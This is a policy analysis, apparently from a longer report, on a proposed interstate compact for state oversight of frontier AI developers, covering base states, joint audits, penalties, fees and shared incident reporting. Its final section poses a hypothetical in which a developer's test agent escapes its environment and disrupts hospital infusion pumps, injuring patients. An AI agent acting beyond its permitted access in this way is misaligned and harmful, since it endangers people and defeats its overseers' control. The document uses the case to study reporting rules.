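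Larkfield has no base under any of these tests, because its managers and safety staff are in Texas. In the European Union, such a company would have no single regulator, as described below. Under the UCR, by contrast, a carrier whose home state does not take part uses a participating state where it has an office. If it has no such office, it picks a participating state nearby or from a list for its region. If Larkfield's headquarters were in Dallas, the nearest member of a three-state compact would be Illinois, and if they were in El Paso, it would be California. Distance matters somewhat for inspecting trucks but has no bearing on which state could best supervise an AI company.

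The compact's commission should assign outside companies to members in turn, adjusting for each agency's workload, and keep each assignment for several years. Assigning each company to the member where it has the most users sounds more principled, but it would usually send companies to California, which has the largest population and would already have the most developers. Larkfield would not need an office in its base state, only a named employee who could answer questions and produce records.

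A Paris company would get the same treatment. If it had a sales office in New York and no safety staff there, the office would be a convenient mailing address but should not determine the company's base. If the company later moved its head of safety to New York, the ordinary test would apply.

The states also need a rule for companies that relocate during an investigation. Suppose Illinois is examining a late report from Larkfield when the company moves its safety team from Texas to San Francisco. California should receive new filings from the next quarter, and Illinois should finish its examination. European data protection authorities take a different approach. Their joint board said in a 2019 opinion that the lead role in a case can pass to another country's regulator at any time before a final decision. That keeps the lead regulator close to the company, but a move can delay an investigation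 by months while new staff read the file.

### Europe's lead authority

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, a company that handles data in several member countries deals mainly with one lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides how to use the data, the regulator of that office's country takes the lead instead. The European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, added in 2024 that an office counts only if it makes those decisions and can have them carried out. If the decisions come from outside the EU, the company has no lead authority and answers to each national regulator separately.

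The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the lead does not accept an objection, the board settles the dispute by a two-thirds vote, and its decision binds the lead. This gives the other members much more power than the trucking agreements do, because they can change the result of a pending case.

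The leading example is a 2021 decision on WhatsApp. Ireland was the lead authority, as it is for much of the American technology industry, and in December 2018 it began examining whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision with a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other regulators objected. The board found additional violations and told Ireland to reconsider the fine, taking into account the whole Facebook group's revenue and all the violations together. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

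This happened more than once. In July 2022, Ireland's regulator sent the others a draft order for Meta to stop sending European users' data to the United States, but it did not propose a fine. The board required one, and the final decision in 2023 set it at €1.2 billion. The other regulators did not need to open separate cases, and Meta still faced only one decision.

The votes did much less to speed Ireland up. The board could correct Ireland's draft but had little power to make Ireland write one, and the WhatsApp draft took two years, longer than the whole dispute that followed. Ireland's defenders point out, fairly, that its cases are the largest and most bitterly contested in Europe, and that it has imposed far more in fines than any other authority. But some of that total exists because the other authorities insisted on it.

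The EU adopted a procedural reform in late 2025 to reduce the delay. It gives the lead authority 15 months for an ordinary investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex, and 12 months under a simplified procedure. The lead must also share a summary of the main issues early, so that disagreements surface before it writes a full draft. Under these deadlines, the WhatsApp draft would have been late for an ordinary case but on time for a complex one. The new rules apply from April 2027, so nobody knows yet whether regulators will meet the deadlines.

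### Would California decide for everyone?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Whether a compact assigned developers to states by headquarters or by the location of their safety staff, California would become the base for most of the leading developers, as Ireland did in Europe. The objection is that if California's agency were short of staff or reluctant to upset a local industry, oversight would suffer in every member state.

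The point about capacity seems right. California's incident reports go to its emergency services office, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not create a registration system for that office to run. The state could hire specialists, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it supervises. New York has at least created an office for the purpose.

Leniency is harder to predict. California has the most tax revenue and jobs to lose if developers leave. Its record so far is mixed. Newsom vetoed the stronger SB 1047, then signed the first of the three current laws, and the state's November recommendations go beyond New York's rules in several respects. The worry is that the other states would have trouble noticing if California became lenient, more than that it is lenient today. Other states can estimate the money they lose when a truck's base state neglects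 its audits, but if a base state only skims a risk summary, there is no visible effect until an accident.

The problem is simple to solve for registration alone, because California doesn't require registration and need not take part at first. If New York and Illinois formed a two-member agreement, every Californian developer would count as an outside company, and the two agencies could divide them evenly. Anthropic might register through New York and OpenAI through Illinois. California could join later if it adopted registration, and by then the other two states would have experienced staff.

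Once California is a member, the safest course is to limit which of the base state's decisions bind the other states. If the base state accepts a disclosure statement as complete, the others should have to accept it too, since a missing address does little harm. But its opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate should not bind them. New York, for example, could rely on that opinion when it agreed and carry out its own review when it did not.

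Europe's binding vote would fit less well. The Irish regulator sets fines itself, so a board can tell it to set a higher one. Under the three American laws, an attorney general has to sue for the larger penalties, and a court decides the amount. It would be odd for New York and Illinois to order California's elected attorney general to seek a larger penalty, and the order would invite the constitutional objections to delegation that Colorado's court raised against the insurance compact. Allowing a dissatisfied state to join the case, or to bring its own if the base state declines, would achieve most of the same result. So would allowing any other member to take over an inquiry that California had not finished within, say, nine months.

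### Joint examinations

States can also rely less on one agency by sending their own examiners to join its audits. In 2020, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state financial regulators, introduced a single examination for large payments companies that operate nationwide, building on the shared licensing reviews for that industry. One state leads a team of examiners from several states, and the company answers one set of questions instead of dozens.

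A joint examination of Larkfield might run as follows:

1. The base state, here Illinois, collects questions from New York and California and sends Larkfield one request for documents.
2. A team with at least one examiner from each state spends a week in Texas, reading the internal assessments behind the quarterly summaries and interviewing the staff who wrote them.
3. The team writes one account of the facts, which all three states accept as evidence.
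4. Each state decides for itself whether those facts break its law, and may attach a dissent.

It is important that the states agree on the facts but each judge the law separately, so that a disagreement over the phrase "in detail" in New York's law doesn't delay the other states. This arrangement also lets small teams learn from each other, which matters because few officials anywhere have examined a frontier developer.

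The states would need new legal authority before they could conduct joint examinations. The Illinois act requires its agency to review incident reports and lets it receive summaries and audit reports, but no section lets officials inspect a developer's offices or question its staff. The act relies on the private auditor for that. If a compact promised joint examinations without creating the power to conduct them, the states would depend on Larkfield to cooperate voluntarily.

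### Using one audit in several states

Only Illinois currently requires an annual audit. California or New York could accept the Illinois audit report as evidence that a company follows its published framework, which would save that state some work without adding any for Larkfield. If either state later requires an audit too, it could accept the Illinois audit instead of requiring a second one.

Other states would see only part of the report. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, even the state's own agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy, and any further access they request is also redacted. The developer may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify each kind where it can. The missing passages could easily cover how a model might evade its monitoring. A New York official would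 be relying on the auditor's judgement about material that no official in any state had read.

The act also leaves a way to fix this, because Larkfield must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. A compact could let a joint team read that copy at Larkfield's offices without taking one away. Illinois already lets a developer restrict its auditor in similar ways, including by limiting note-taking and requiring the auditor to review documents on the premises, so the arrangement should not alarm a company's security staff.

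The two states' standards also differ. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Illinois section on frameworks and transparency, but a company that has done so may still not meet New York's more demanding wording. The cheapest remedy is a short supplement in which the same auditor answers a few additional questions for New York during the same visit. The supplement could also cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit leaves out.

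States then have to agree on who may audit. Illinois leaves each developer to check that its auditor meets the act's conditions, while California's AB 1405 creates a public registry. The bill's 2025 text, since amended, required AI auditors to enrol with the state before auditing under state law and let the public report auditors' misconduct. If the final rules work like that, the registry will show who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but not whether the auditor understands frontier models.

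The two approaches fit together reasonably well. A compact could require auditors to enrol in California and meet Illinois's tests, and let any member state examine a complaint. If one state removed an auditor for selling favourable reports, the others should immediately stop accepting new work from that auditor and review its earlier work. The timing is tight, since Illinois's audit duty starts only a month after California's deadline for key work on its registry. Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before the duty starts, so some developers will probably hire an auditor before they know whether the registry will list it.

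Under recognition, if the single firm auditing Larkfield misses a serious flaw, all three states will miss it, a risk that separate audits do not carry. Requiring a developer to change auditors every few years would help, although there may be too few qualified firms at first to make that practical.

### False filings and double penalties

Suppose Larkfield files one disclosure statement with its base state and leaves out an investor who owns 7% of the company. New York and Illinois both rely on the statement, so both have grounds to complain. Today each agency could fine Larkfield $1,000 for every day the error went uncorrected, for a total of $200,000 after 100 days.

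Only the base state should bring a case for this sort of mistake, because it received the document, its staff can prove what the company told them, and the harm is the same everywhere. The compact should treat the resulting penalty as settling the matter in all member states, just as paying the base jurisdiction settles a trucking company's fees.

Under the Illinois law, the agency deals with errors in the disclosure statement after a hearing, but only the Attorney General can sue over more serious false statements about safety: a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk, or a large developer's false claim that it follows its own framework. A company has a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances. The two routes may overlap, because the Attorney General can also sue a company that fails to transmit a "compliant document".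 Submitting an inaccurate list of owners arguably counts as such a failure, which would expose Larkfield to the larger penalty as well as the daily one.

The Illinois text gives its Attorney General the exclusive right to bring these cases, so California's Attorney General could not recover an Illinois penalty even if California were Larkfield's base. Changing that would be difficult and probably unwise, since attorneys general are elected and seldom give up a well-known case. But they cooperate readily. In 2022, for example, forty of them, led by Oregon's and Nebraska's, settled a case with Google over location tracking for $391.5 million. One or two offices did most of the work, and each state approved the result under its own law.

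The Constitution would not stop several states from each penalizing Larkfield for the same lie. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a man's murder conviction in Alabama after he had pleaded guilty in Georgia to the same killing, because each state was enforcing its own law. A developer can expect no more protection for a lie in a risk summary. Protection against repeated penalties has to come from the compact or from each state's statute, particularly because duties under the Illinois act are cumulative with those under other laws.

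A workable rule would give the base state's attorney general 90 days to bring a case, invite the others to join it, or hand it over. Any penalty one member collected for an act would be subtracted from what another could collect for the same act. If California had collected $600,000 over a false summary and an Illinois court thought the conduct deserved $1 million, Illinois could collect the remaining $400,000. This is better than a strict limit of one case, which would let a company settle cheaply with a friendly state and prevent the others from bringing cases.

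The members would have to define "the same act" carefully. Sending one false summary to three states is a single act, while staying silent for three weeks after an accident and then giving a false account of it is two. Members should also count each other's findings when they decide whether a violation is the company's first. Under the current laws, a developer could probably pay a first-violation penalty in each state in turn and never face the $3 million maximum for repeat violations.

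States may argue more about penalty money than about the principle of deferring to one another. Illinois pays what it recovers into a fund linked to its Attorney General's office, so that office loses income whenever it leaves a case to another state. A compact could divide penalties among the states that helped with the case, as attorneys general commonly do in joint settlements.

### What the other members keep

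Under the trucking agreements, the base state handles paperwork and auditing, while the other states still police their own roads. A frontier AI compact should divide the work similarly.

Each member state would receive its own copy of every report as soon as Larkfield files it, and would keep the right to question the company. It would normally send questions through the base state, but could ask Larkfield directly if it had no answer within a few days. It would also keep its criminal law, its consumer protection law and its residents' right to sue. Its legislature could still impose duties that the compact did not cover, but the state would have to collect any additional filings itself.

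After an accident, the state where people were hurt should lead the inquiry into what happened there, even if another state is the base state. If a model disables computers in Chicago, Illinois's police and hospital regulators have access to the witnesses. The base state would share what it knows about the company's controls and could investigate whether the same failure threatens other places.

Emergencies justify the widest exception. When people's rights need urgent protection, European law lets a national regulator bypass the lead authority and impose temporary measures in its own territory for up to three months. American states have fewer emergency powers to reserve for now, because none of the three AI laws lets an agency order a developer to stop running a model. California's November report recommends such a power. If the legislature creates it, California should be able to use it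 against any developer with users in the state without waiting for the base state's consent, but should have to send the other members its reasons the same day.

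## Dividing fees among states

If one base state registers and audits Larkfield for the others, the member states have to decide what Larkfield pays and how much each state receives. The formulas that the trucking agreements use to divide money may not suit this kind of charge, though they would be easy to copy. Trucks wear out roads a little more with every mile, but an official needs about as long to read Larkfield's quarterly summary whether the company has ten thousand users in the state or ten million.

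### New York's assessment

A regulatory fee pays for overseeing the companies that owe it, while a tax can fund any state spending. New York's charge is a fee by that definition because New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* ties it to what the Department of Financial Services spends on administering the act, including indirect costs.

Whether a charge is a tax or a regulatory fee affects where a company can challenge it and how a state can enact it. The federal Tax Injunction Act keeps most challenges to state taxes out of federal court, but a company can usually challenge a true regulatory fee there. In California, a tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. Proposition 26, which California voters passed in 2010, treats a charge as a tax unless it fits an exception, such as the one for the reasonable costs of licensing, investigations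 and audits. The state must also show that each payer's share is reasonably related to the burden the payer puts on the regulator or the benefit the payer receives. A California fee based on user numbers could fail that requirement if the number of users had little to do with the regulator's workload.

As of late November 2026, New York does not appear to have published a formula or an amount for its assessments. The National Law Review guide says only that assessment payments "also require attention". The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), so companies can register before they know what they will owe.

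Each developer's fee could vary enormously, depending on how the department calculates the "pro rata" shares that the law requires. Suppose eight large developers register, they and their affiliates have combined revenue of $1 trillion, and the department recovers $10.4 million from them in a year. That $10.4 million is the state's implementation budget, which includes computer systems it may not have to buy again. Equal shares would cost each company $1.3 million. If the department instead divided the bill in proportion to total revenue, Larkfield, with revenue of $2 billion, would owe $20,800, and a company with a huge advertising business would pay most of the cost of overseeing the others.

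The department's existing assessments suggest what it might do. Under the Financial Services Law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, insurers pay in proportion to their premiums for risks in New York, while banks and virtual currency firms pay in whatever proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable". The section does not mention AI developers, but a catch-all clause spreads otherwise uncovered costs over insurers, banks and virtual currency firms. Read literally, that clause could charge insurers for unrecovered AI costs, for instance if developers never paid for work the department did before registration began.

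New York's virtual currency formula is probably the closest model, since it also covers a small group of technology companies. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Background* limits the charge to the cost of overseeing the licensed activity, and a firm with two licences receives two bills. The formula has a variable part for supervision and a fixed part for everything else. Arnold & Porter (2023) describe the fixed part as the baseline cost of examining licensees.

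For the variable part, the department adds up the hours its staff spend on supervision and multiplies them by an hourly rate that covers pay, benefits and some overhead. It allocates half the hours by the number of transactions each firm handles in New York and half by the value of the currency it holds for customers. On each measure, the department sorts firms into small, medium and large groups and assigns 5% of total hours to the small group, 15% to the medium and 30% to the large. Firms in each group split its hours equally. All licensees share the remaining cost equally.

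Suppose there are ten licensees, supervision costs $6 million and everything else costs $4 million. If only one firm is large on both measures, it pays 60% of the supervision costs, or $3.6 million, plus a $400,000 share of the rest. But *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023) describes each group's hours as divided by the total number of licensees, which would reduce the same firm's supervision bill to $360,000. The codified text, in New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Definitions*, divides by the number of firms in the same group, so the larger figure seems right. That method would be risky for frontier AI, where a group could easily contain only one company. A developer that barely crossed the line between medium and large could have to pay for most of the regulator's supervision.

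The billing method would transfer more easily. Under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process*, each firm pays four quarterly estimates, and a final bill then adjusts the total to the actual cost. A new office like DIGIT will need that adjustment because nobody knows yet how much time the reports will take.

DIGIT would also have to decide which costs to include in the fees. The Binghamton University centre that will help it review frameworks has $55 million in donations and capital, Infobae reports. Donor-funded work costs the department nothing, so it should have no cost to pass on to developers. If the department starts paying the centre for reviews, developers' fees will probably include that cost.

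### Miles and brackets

Each member of the International Registration Plan sets a full annual fee for a truck, which depends on its weight and other details. Code of Maine Rules' *FEES (IRP Plan, Article IV)* gives the formula: multiply that full fee by the share of the fleet's distance travelled in the state. The company's total is the sum over all the states:

total fee = (state 1's full fee × state 1's share of distance) + (state 2's full fee × state 2's share) + …

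DC DMV's *IRP Apportioned Fee Calculations* works through an example of an 80,000-pound truck that drives 25,000 miles in each of four jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Share of distance | Full fee | Apportioned fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 25% | $2,325 | $581.25 |
| Delaware | 25% | $1,390 | $347.50 |
| Maryland | 25% | $1,280 | $320.00 |
| Virginia | 25% | $1,328 | $332.00 |
| Total | 100% | $6,323 | $1,580.75 |

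The truck's owner pays a weighted average of the four fees, instead of $6,323 for four full registrations. Each jurisdiction still sets its own rate, so Maryland can charge less than the District without the two having to agree. But the plan requires record-keeping. According to Ohio BMV, audits under the plan are meant to determine the fleet's total distance and the percentage in each member jurisdiction.

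Under the Unified Carrier Registration Agreement (UCR), each company pays its base state one annual fee based on how many vehicles it has, as the UCR Plan's *Fee Brackets* explains. Each state is entitled to a fixed annual amount, which Congress based on what the state had collected under older registration programmes. That amount does not depend on mileage or the number of trucks, so nobody needs to know where the trucks went. A state that collects more than its entitlement sends the excess to a common fund, which tops up the states that collect less.

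Because the total is fixed, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has to adjust the fees. It reduced them by about 9.1% for 2018 so that revenue would not exceed the legal maximum (FMCSA, 2018). For 2027 it raised them by an average of 20%, as announced in *Fees for the Unified Carrier Registration Plan and Agreement*. PRIA's *Truckers Brace for 20% Fee Hike in Carrier Registration Plan*, an automated summary, attributes the increase to a projected shortfall of $21.79 million against required revenue of $118 million.

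Fee brackets are simple but crude, because companies in the same bracket can pay very different amounts per vehicle. CCJ's *FMCSA set to hike UCR fees 20%* reports that the smallest companies, with up to two vehicles, will pay $55 instead of $46. PRIA lists a fee of $5,548 for fleets of 101 to 1,000, so a company with 101 trucks pays about $55 per truck, while one with 1,000 pays about $5.55.

An AI compact could copy this without counting users. Suppose three states need $1,000,000, $600,000 and $400,000 a year to run their programmes. Four smaller developers could pay $100,000 each and four larger ones $400,000 each, for a total of $2 million, and each state would take its fixed amount. Legislators would have to revisit the amounts regularly. Basing them on what states used to collect would make little sense for agencies that have existed for a few months.

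### The mileage formula applied to Larkfield

The figures here are hypothetical. States A, B and C have joined a compact, and their full fees for a developer of Larkfield's size are $1,000,000, $600,000 and $400,000. Of Larkfield's activity in those three states, half is in State A, 30% in State B and 20% in State C. The three states together account for only 40% of its activity in the country.

| State | Full fee | Share of activity among members | Fee | Share of national activity | Fee |
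|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | 50% | $500,000 | 20% | $200,000 |
| B | $600,000 | 30% | $180,000 | 12% | $72,000 |
| C | $400,000 | 20% | $80,000 | 8% | $32,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | 100% | $760,000 | 40% | $304,000 |

The two totals differ only in the denominator, the total activity against which the states measure their shares. If the denominator covers only member states, the shares add up to 100% and Larkfield pays one weighted-average fee. A denominator that covers the whole country also includes the 60% of Larkfield's activity that falls in states that charge nothing.

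This seldom matters to truckers, because almost every state belongs to the plan. A 1991 federal law required every state except Alaska and Hawaii to join by 1996, according to the North Dakota Department of Transportation. An AI compact with three members would face the choice from the start.

The right denominator depends on what the full fee pays for. If State A spends $1,000,000 a year overseeing Larkfield, State B spends $600,000 and State C spends $400,000, even the larger total leaves them $1.24 million short. To break even, they would have to multiply their full fees by about 2.6 with members as the denominator, or by about 6.6 with the whole country, and the fees would then bear little relation to what any state spends.

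Suppose instead that each full fee is what a state would spend doing the whole job alone, and that the states share the job. They then need to pay for the work only once, and $760,000 is a plausible price. The natural denominator includes only member states, since a nonmember such as Ohio does none of the work and has no claim to a share. The national denominator would still leave most of the bill unpaid, although it would suit a charge for work that grows with local use, such as answering residents' complaints.

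The mileage formula works for oversight only if the states have already stopped duplicating each other's work. A compact that adopted the formula while three agencies still read the same summaries would run out of money.

### What to measure

The formula also needs a substitute for miles. The table compares five measures that states could use to divide a common bill.

| Measure | Data the states need | How someone could game it |
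|---|---|---|
| Users | Each developer's count by state, with one definition of a user | A developer counts only people who pay, or only those who log in |
| Revenue | Sales by state, with AI sales separated from everything else | A developer sells its model in a bundle with office software and assigns most of the price to the software |
| Population | The census | Hardly possible for a company, though each state will favour whichever measure suits it |
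| Equal shares | A count of the members or payers | A group registers several affiliates as one payer |
| Oversight cost | Staff timesheets and overhead accounts from each agency | An agency logs too many hours or charges its general overhead to the programme |

User numbers are the closest equivalent to the miles used to divide trucking fees, but users are a less uniform unit than miles. One person might ask a chatbot a question once a month, while another runs fifty AI agents all day. A compact could instead count usage, which developers already measure for billing, but then one bank's trading desk in Manhattan might count for more than all the households in the Bronx combined.

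Revenue reflects that difference better and keeps registration fees low for small free services. New York's insurance assessment shows that a revenue measure can work when companies already report their sales by state. AI companies have no similar reporting tradition, and the largest ones also sell a great deal besides AI.

Population is a simple basis for dividing any cost that the states share, and it may be the best one. By the 2020 census, a cost shared by California, New York and Illinois would be split 54.5%, 27.8% and 17.7%, respectively. Actual user shares would probably be similar, because these products are for the general public. Census figures are free, developers cannot dispute them, and using them does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets.

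Equal shares are even simpler. Oregon uses them to recover its own membership fee for the International Registration Plan, dividing the fee by the number of applications it received in the previous year, according to the statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *International Registration Plan fee*. The previous year's count is close enough when thousands of truckers apply, but if there were only eight developers and two left, a quarter of the bill would go unpaid. Equal shares are also hard on smaller companies, since one with revenue of $501 million would owe as much as Google.

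Actual cost is the fairest measure in principle and best fits California's rule on fees. It also reverses the usual problem, because the agencies have an incentive to exaggerate their costs and the companies have every reason to check them. New York already charges virtual currency firms for the expenses of examining them. If examiners from three states spent a week at Larkfield's offices, each state could bill Larkfield for its own staff's hours and travel.

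### What the Constitution requires

The main test for state taxes on interstate business comes from *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977). A company that carried new cars from a Mississippi railhead to dealers challenged the state's tax on doing business there. The Supreme Court upheld the tax and set four conditions for such taxes. The taxed activity must have a substantial nexus with the state, and the tax must be fairly apportioned, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to services the state provides.

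Courts check apportionment partly by testing for internal consistency. They imagine that every state has passed the same law and ask whether a company that works across state lines would then pay more than one that works in a single state. The mileage formula for the DC truck passes this test because the truck's shares would add up to 100% if every state used the formula.

The Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat truck taxes by five votes to four in *American Trucking v. Scheiner* (1987). The state charged heavy trucks $36 an axle each year, however far they drove there, and had earlier charged a flat $25 for an identification marker. It also cut registration fees for local trucks by enough to offset the axle tax. Out-of-state trucks paid about five times as much per mile as local ones. The Court held that such flat taxes would deter trade if every state imposed them.

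New York's assessment is open to the same objection if the department bills in equal shares. If all fifty states charged Larkfield $1.3 million, it would pay $65 million a year, more than 3% of its revenue, while a developer that served only New Yorkers would pay $1.3 million. A company can raise this objection even though no such local developer exists, because the internal consistency test is hypothetical.

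The state has two decent replies. The first is that *Scheiner* left room for flat charges when a state has no other practical way to collect from users and a finer scale would create real administrative burdens. This argument is weaker than it used to be, since an AI company usually knows roughly where its paying customers are. The second and better reply is that the assessment reimburses the state for a cost that Larkfield causes. In *Evansville-Vanderburgh Airport Authority v. Delta Airlines* (1972), the Court allowed a $1 charge for each departing passenger because it was a fair, if imperfect, approximation of how much the airlines used the airport, and was not excessive compared with the cost. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to regulation that Larkfield did not request.

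The Court was more sympathetic to a flat fee in *American Trucking v. Michigan* (2005). Michigan charged $100 a year for every truck that carried loads between two points inside the state, whether or not the truck also made interstate trips. Some companies that did mostly interstate work but filled spare space with local loads argued that the fee should vary with distance. None of the justices voted to strike it down. The fee applied equally to everyone who did local business, and a truck that paid it in many states would be doing local business in all of them.

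Serving New Yorkers is less clearly local business than hauling Michigan's loads, though New York would say it is local too. Michigan's loads never left the state, while a New Yorker's question to Larkfield may be processed in Virginia, and the oversight that the fee funds covers the company's conduct everywhere. On balance, a modest fee that covers the cost of processing a registration looks safe. A seven-figure charge that ignores how much business the company does in the state is much more vulnerable to challenge, and would become more so with each state that copied it.

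A state with 20% of Larkfield's activity would collect 20% of its full fee if the denominator were the whole country, but half if it were only the members. The 20% fee is hard to criticise. The half fee would still be internally consistent, because the state's share would shrink as others joined, but Larkfield could argue that half a fee for a fifth of its business is out of proportion. The members would also need records showing that the money paid only for work they had divided up. This question does not arise for UCR, because Congress authorised it.

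### The surplus lines tax

The best-documented failure to share money between states concerns surplus lines insurance, which businesses buy when licensed insurers decline a risk. A hotel chain may insure buildings in twenty states with one such policy. Before 2011, its broker had to calculate the tax for each state under rules that sometimes conflicted.

Congress changed this in the Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010. Only the home state of the insured business, usually where it has its head office, may now require payment of the tax. Congress invited states to agree on a way to share the money but did not require it.

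SLIMPACT, the compact that never took effect, would have created a commission to write common rules and a formula for dividing the tax. It needed ten states, or states with more than 40% of the country's surplus lines premiums. Nine joined: Alabama, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, New Mexico, North Dakota, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A rival plan, the Nonadmitted Insurance Multi-State Agreement (NIMA), grew out of work by the national association of insurance commissioners. It opened a clearinghouse in Florida in 2012, but several of the roughly dozen early signatories had dropped out by then. The remaining members dissolved it in 2016.

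The rivalry between the plans contributed to their failure, since a single plan with most of those members would have passed SLIMPACT's threshold. But the states' financial incentives were probably a bigger problem. Suppose a New York company paid a $1 million premium and 40% of the insured property was in Florida. New York's 3.6% tax on the whole premium raised $36,000. Under a sharing agreement, New York would have kept $21,600 and Florida would have taxed the rest of the premium. A state with many head offices would therefore lose money by joining, and California, New York and Texas stayed out of both plans.

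The brokers had little reason to push for sharing either. They had wanted to file and pay in one place, and Congress had already given them that. Under NIMA, they again had to break down each policy by state so that the clearinghouse could divide the tax. For many states, the amounts that changed hands were too small to justify the effort.

A frontier AI compact could repeat this mistake if it let each base state keep the whole fee at first and postponed deciding how to share it. California, the likely base state for most large developers, would then be in New York's position. The members should settle the division in the text they all enact, before any of them relies on the money.

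Florida's claim to a share of the insurance tax rested on buildings in Florida, regardless of who processed the paperwork. An oversight fee, however, should go to the state that does the overseeing. If California examined most of the developers, it would be entitled to most of the fees, and the other states would have no grounds for complaint as long as they did less work.

### Whether the formula is worth its cost

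The trucking plan spreads the cost of its databases and auditors over a very large number of vehicles. An AI compact would have perhaps ten payers. Suppose they shared a $2 million bill equally, so that Larkfield owed $200,000. If the states divided its payment by population, New York would receive about $55,700. If an audit showed that 30% of Larkfield's users in the three states were New Yorkers, New York would instead receive $60,000, but the extra $4,300 would not cover the cost of the audit.

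A compact of this size could work without dividing fees among the states. Each agency would bill developers for the hours it spent on them, much as New York charges for examinations, and only the base state would bill for work that one agency did for all the states. The common website would need a separate charge. If it cost $500,000 a year to run, ten developers could pay $50,000 each, with a lower rate for companies near the $500 million revenue threshold.

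The case for a formula would be stronger if many more states joined, or if legislatures decided to raise more from AI companies than it costs to supervise them. The second change would turn the fee into a tax, and states would then have reason to argue over user counts, because each percentage point could be worth millions of dollars. Until then, the population table is good enough for any cost that the states themselves have to split. If Michigan joined, the members would add its ten million people to the table and recalculate the shares.

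## Filing one report with several states

However the states split the cost, Larkfield still has to report the same facts to several offices within days of an accident. One report could go to all of them, but the reporting periods under the three laws start at different times, and each law protects the report from disclosure only under its own state's public-records law.

### One incident under the present laws

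Larkfield's staff in Texas use the company's newest model as an agent to test software. On the evening of Monday 7 June 2027, a monitoring tool shows that the agent has sent commands to a computer outside the test environment. At noon on Tuesday, an engineer traces the commands to a hospital in Ohio, where infusion pumps stopped that morning and two patients were hurt. A committee of senior staff reviews the logs and concludes at noon on Friday that Larkfield lost control of the model and that the loss of control caused the injuries, which makes the event a critical safety incident.

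In Illinois, the 72 hours start at noon on Tuesday, when Larkfield has enough facts for a reasonable belief. The company's report is due at noon on Friday 11 June, when the committee finishes.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred "or" from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. The New York State Senate text doesn't specify which moment counts when they fall on different days. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the deadline is noon on Monday 14 June, three days after the committee reached its conclusion. A court would probably choose the earlier deadline, because otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying a meeting.

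California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it, according to the copy of its reporting section on Counsel Stack. Larkfield's report is due on 23 June if discovery means the engineer's finding on Tuesday, or on 26 June if it means the committee's conclusion.

If the agent can still reach the hospital's network on Tuesday, the emergency rule applies, and Larkfield would have until noon on Wednesday to warn a suitable authority, such as the police in Ohio. Infobae explains that in New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. California's law links the two duties in similar words, so warning the Ohio police probably would not count as Larkfield's report to California either.

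Larkfield therefore makes three submissions, which reach four offices. Illinois requires a report to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General, but the two must work together on the reporting mechanism, so one submission should be enough.

The states can still end up with different accounts. On 18 June, Larkfield learns that a third patient was hurt and that an engineer had left a permission open by mistake. All three laws allow a developer to amend its report, but none requires it. If Larkfield files in California on 22 June, California will have the new facts while New York and Illinois may still have only the 11 June report.

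The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York's differences from California bring "more friction, not more coherence". In this example, the friction is mainly that lawyers must interpret three starting points while engineers are still containing the model. This is a nuisance, but Larkfield can avoid most of it by sending everyone the same report by noon on Friday. The differences are therefore a better argument for a common form than for having no state rules.

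### What a common form would contain

Most of the form already exists, because all three laws tell the agencies to collect the same four items.

| Item | Present law | Place in a shared form |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | All three states | Common part |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | All three states | Common part |
| Short, plain description | All three states | Common part |
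| Whether it involved internal use of the model | All three forms ask, but Illinois omits it from its list of what a developer must disclose | Common part |
| When the company first had a reasonable belief, and when it made its determination | No state asks | Common part, because the deadlines depend on it |
| Further facts after the incident | New York's regulator, DIGIT, may require them by regulation | New York supplement, unless the others follow |
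| Incidents with models below the frontier threshold | California and Illinois encourage reports | Optional page for those two states |

The system should also give each incident a number that all three states share. Each state must publish annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting with California in 2027. The hospital accident could appear in all three states' reports, and a reader adding up the totals would count it three times. The agencies could use the shared number to remove duplicates before publishing.

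Members of the public can report incidents too. If the hospital's computer manager reported only to California, the other states might not hear for days. A shared form could send the tip to every agency, but it should label it as unverified, since anyone can accuse a company of losing control of a model.

### Why the shortest deadline wins

A common form does not change the legal deadlines. If the states gave the shared report a 15-day deadline, a company that used all 15 days would break the law in New York and Illinois. Without new legislation, the joint system has to use a 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours should start at the moment of reasonable belief, because a report filed by then is on time in all three states under any interpretation.

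California's law would still allow 15 days, so a developer could fairly object that the common form gives California an early and incomplete account that the law doesn't yet require. The website could hold California's copy until the fifteenth day, but then California's officials might read about the accident in the newspaper before they received the report. It would make more sense for the developer to accept the earlier date in exchange for filing once.

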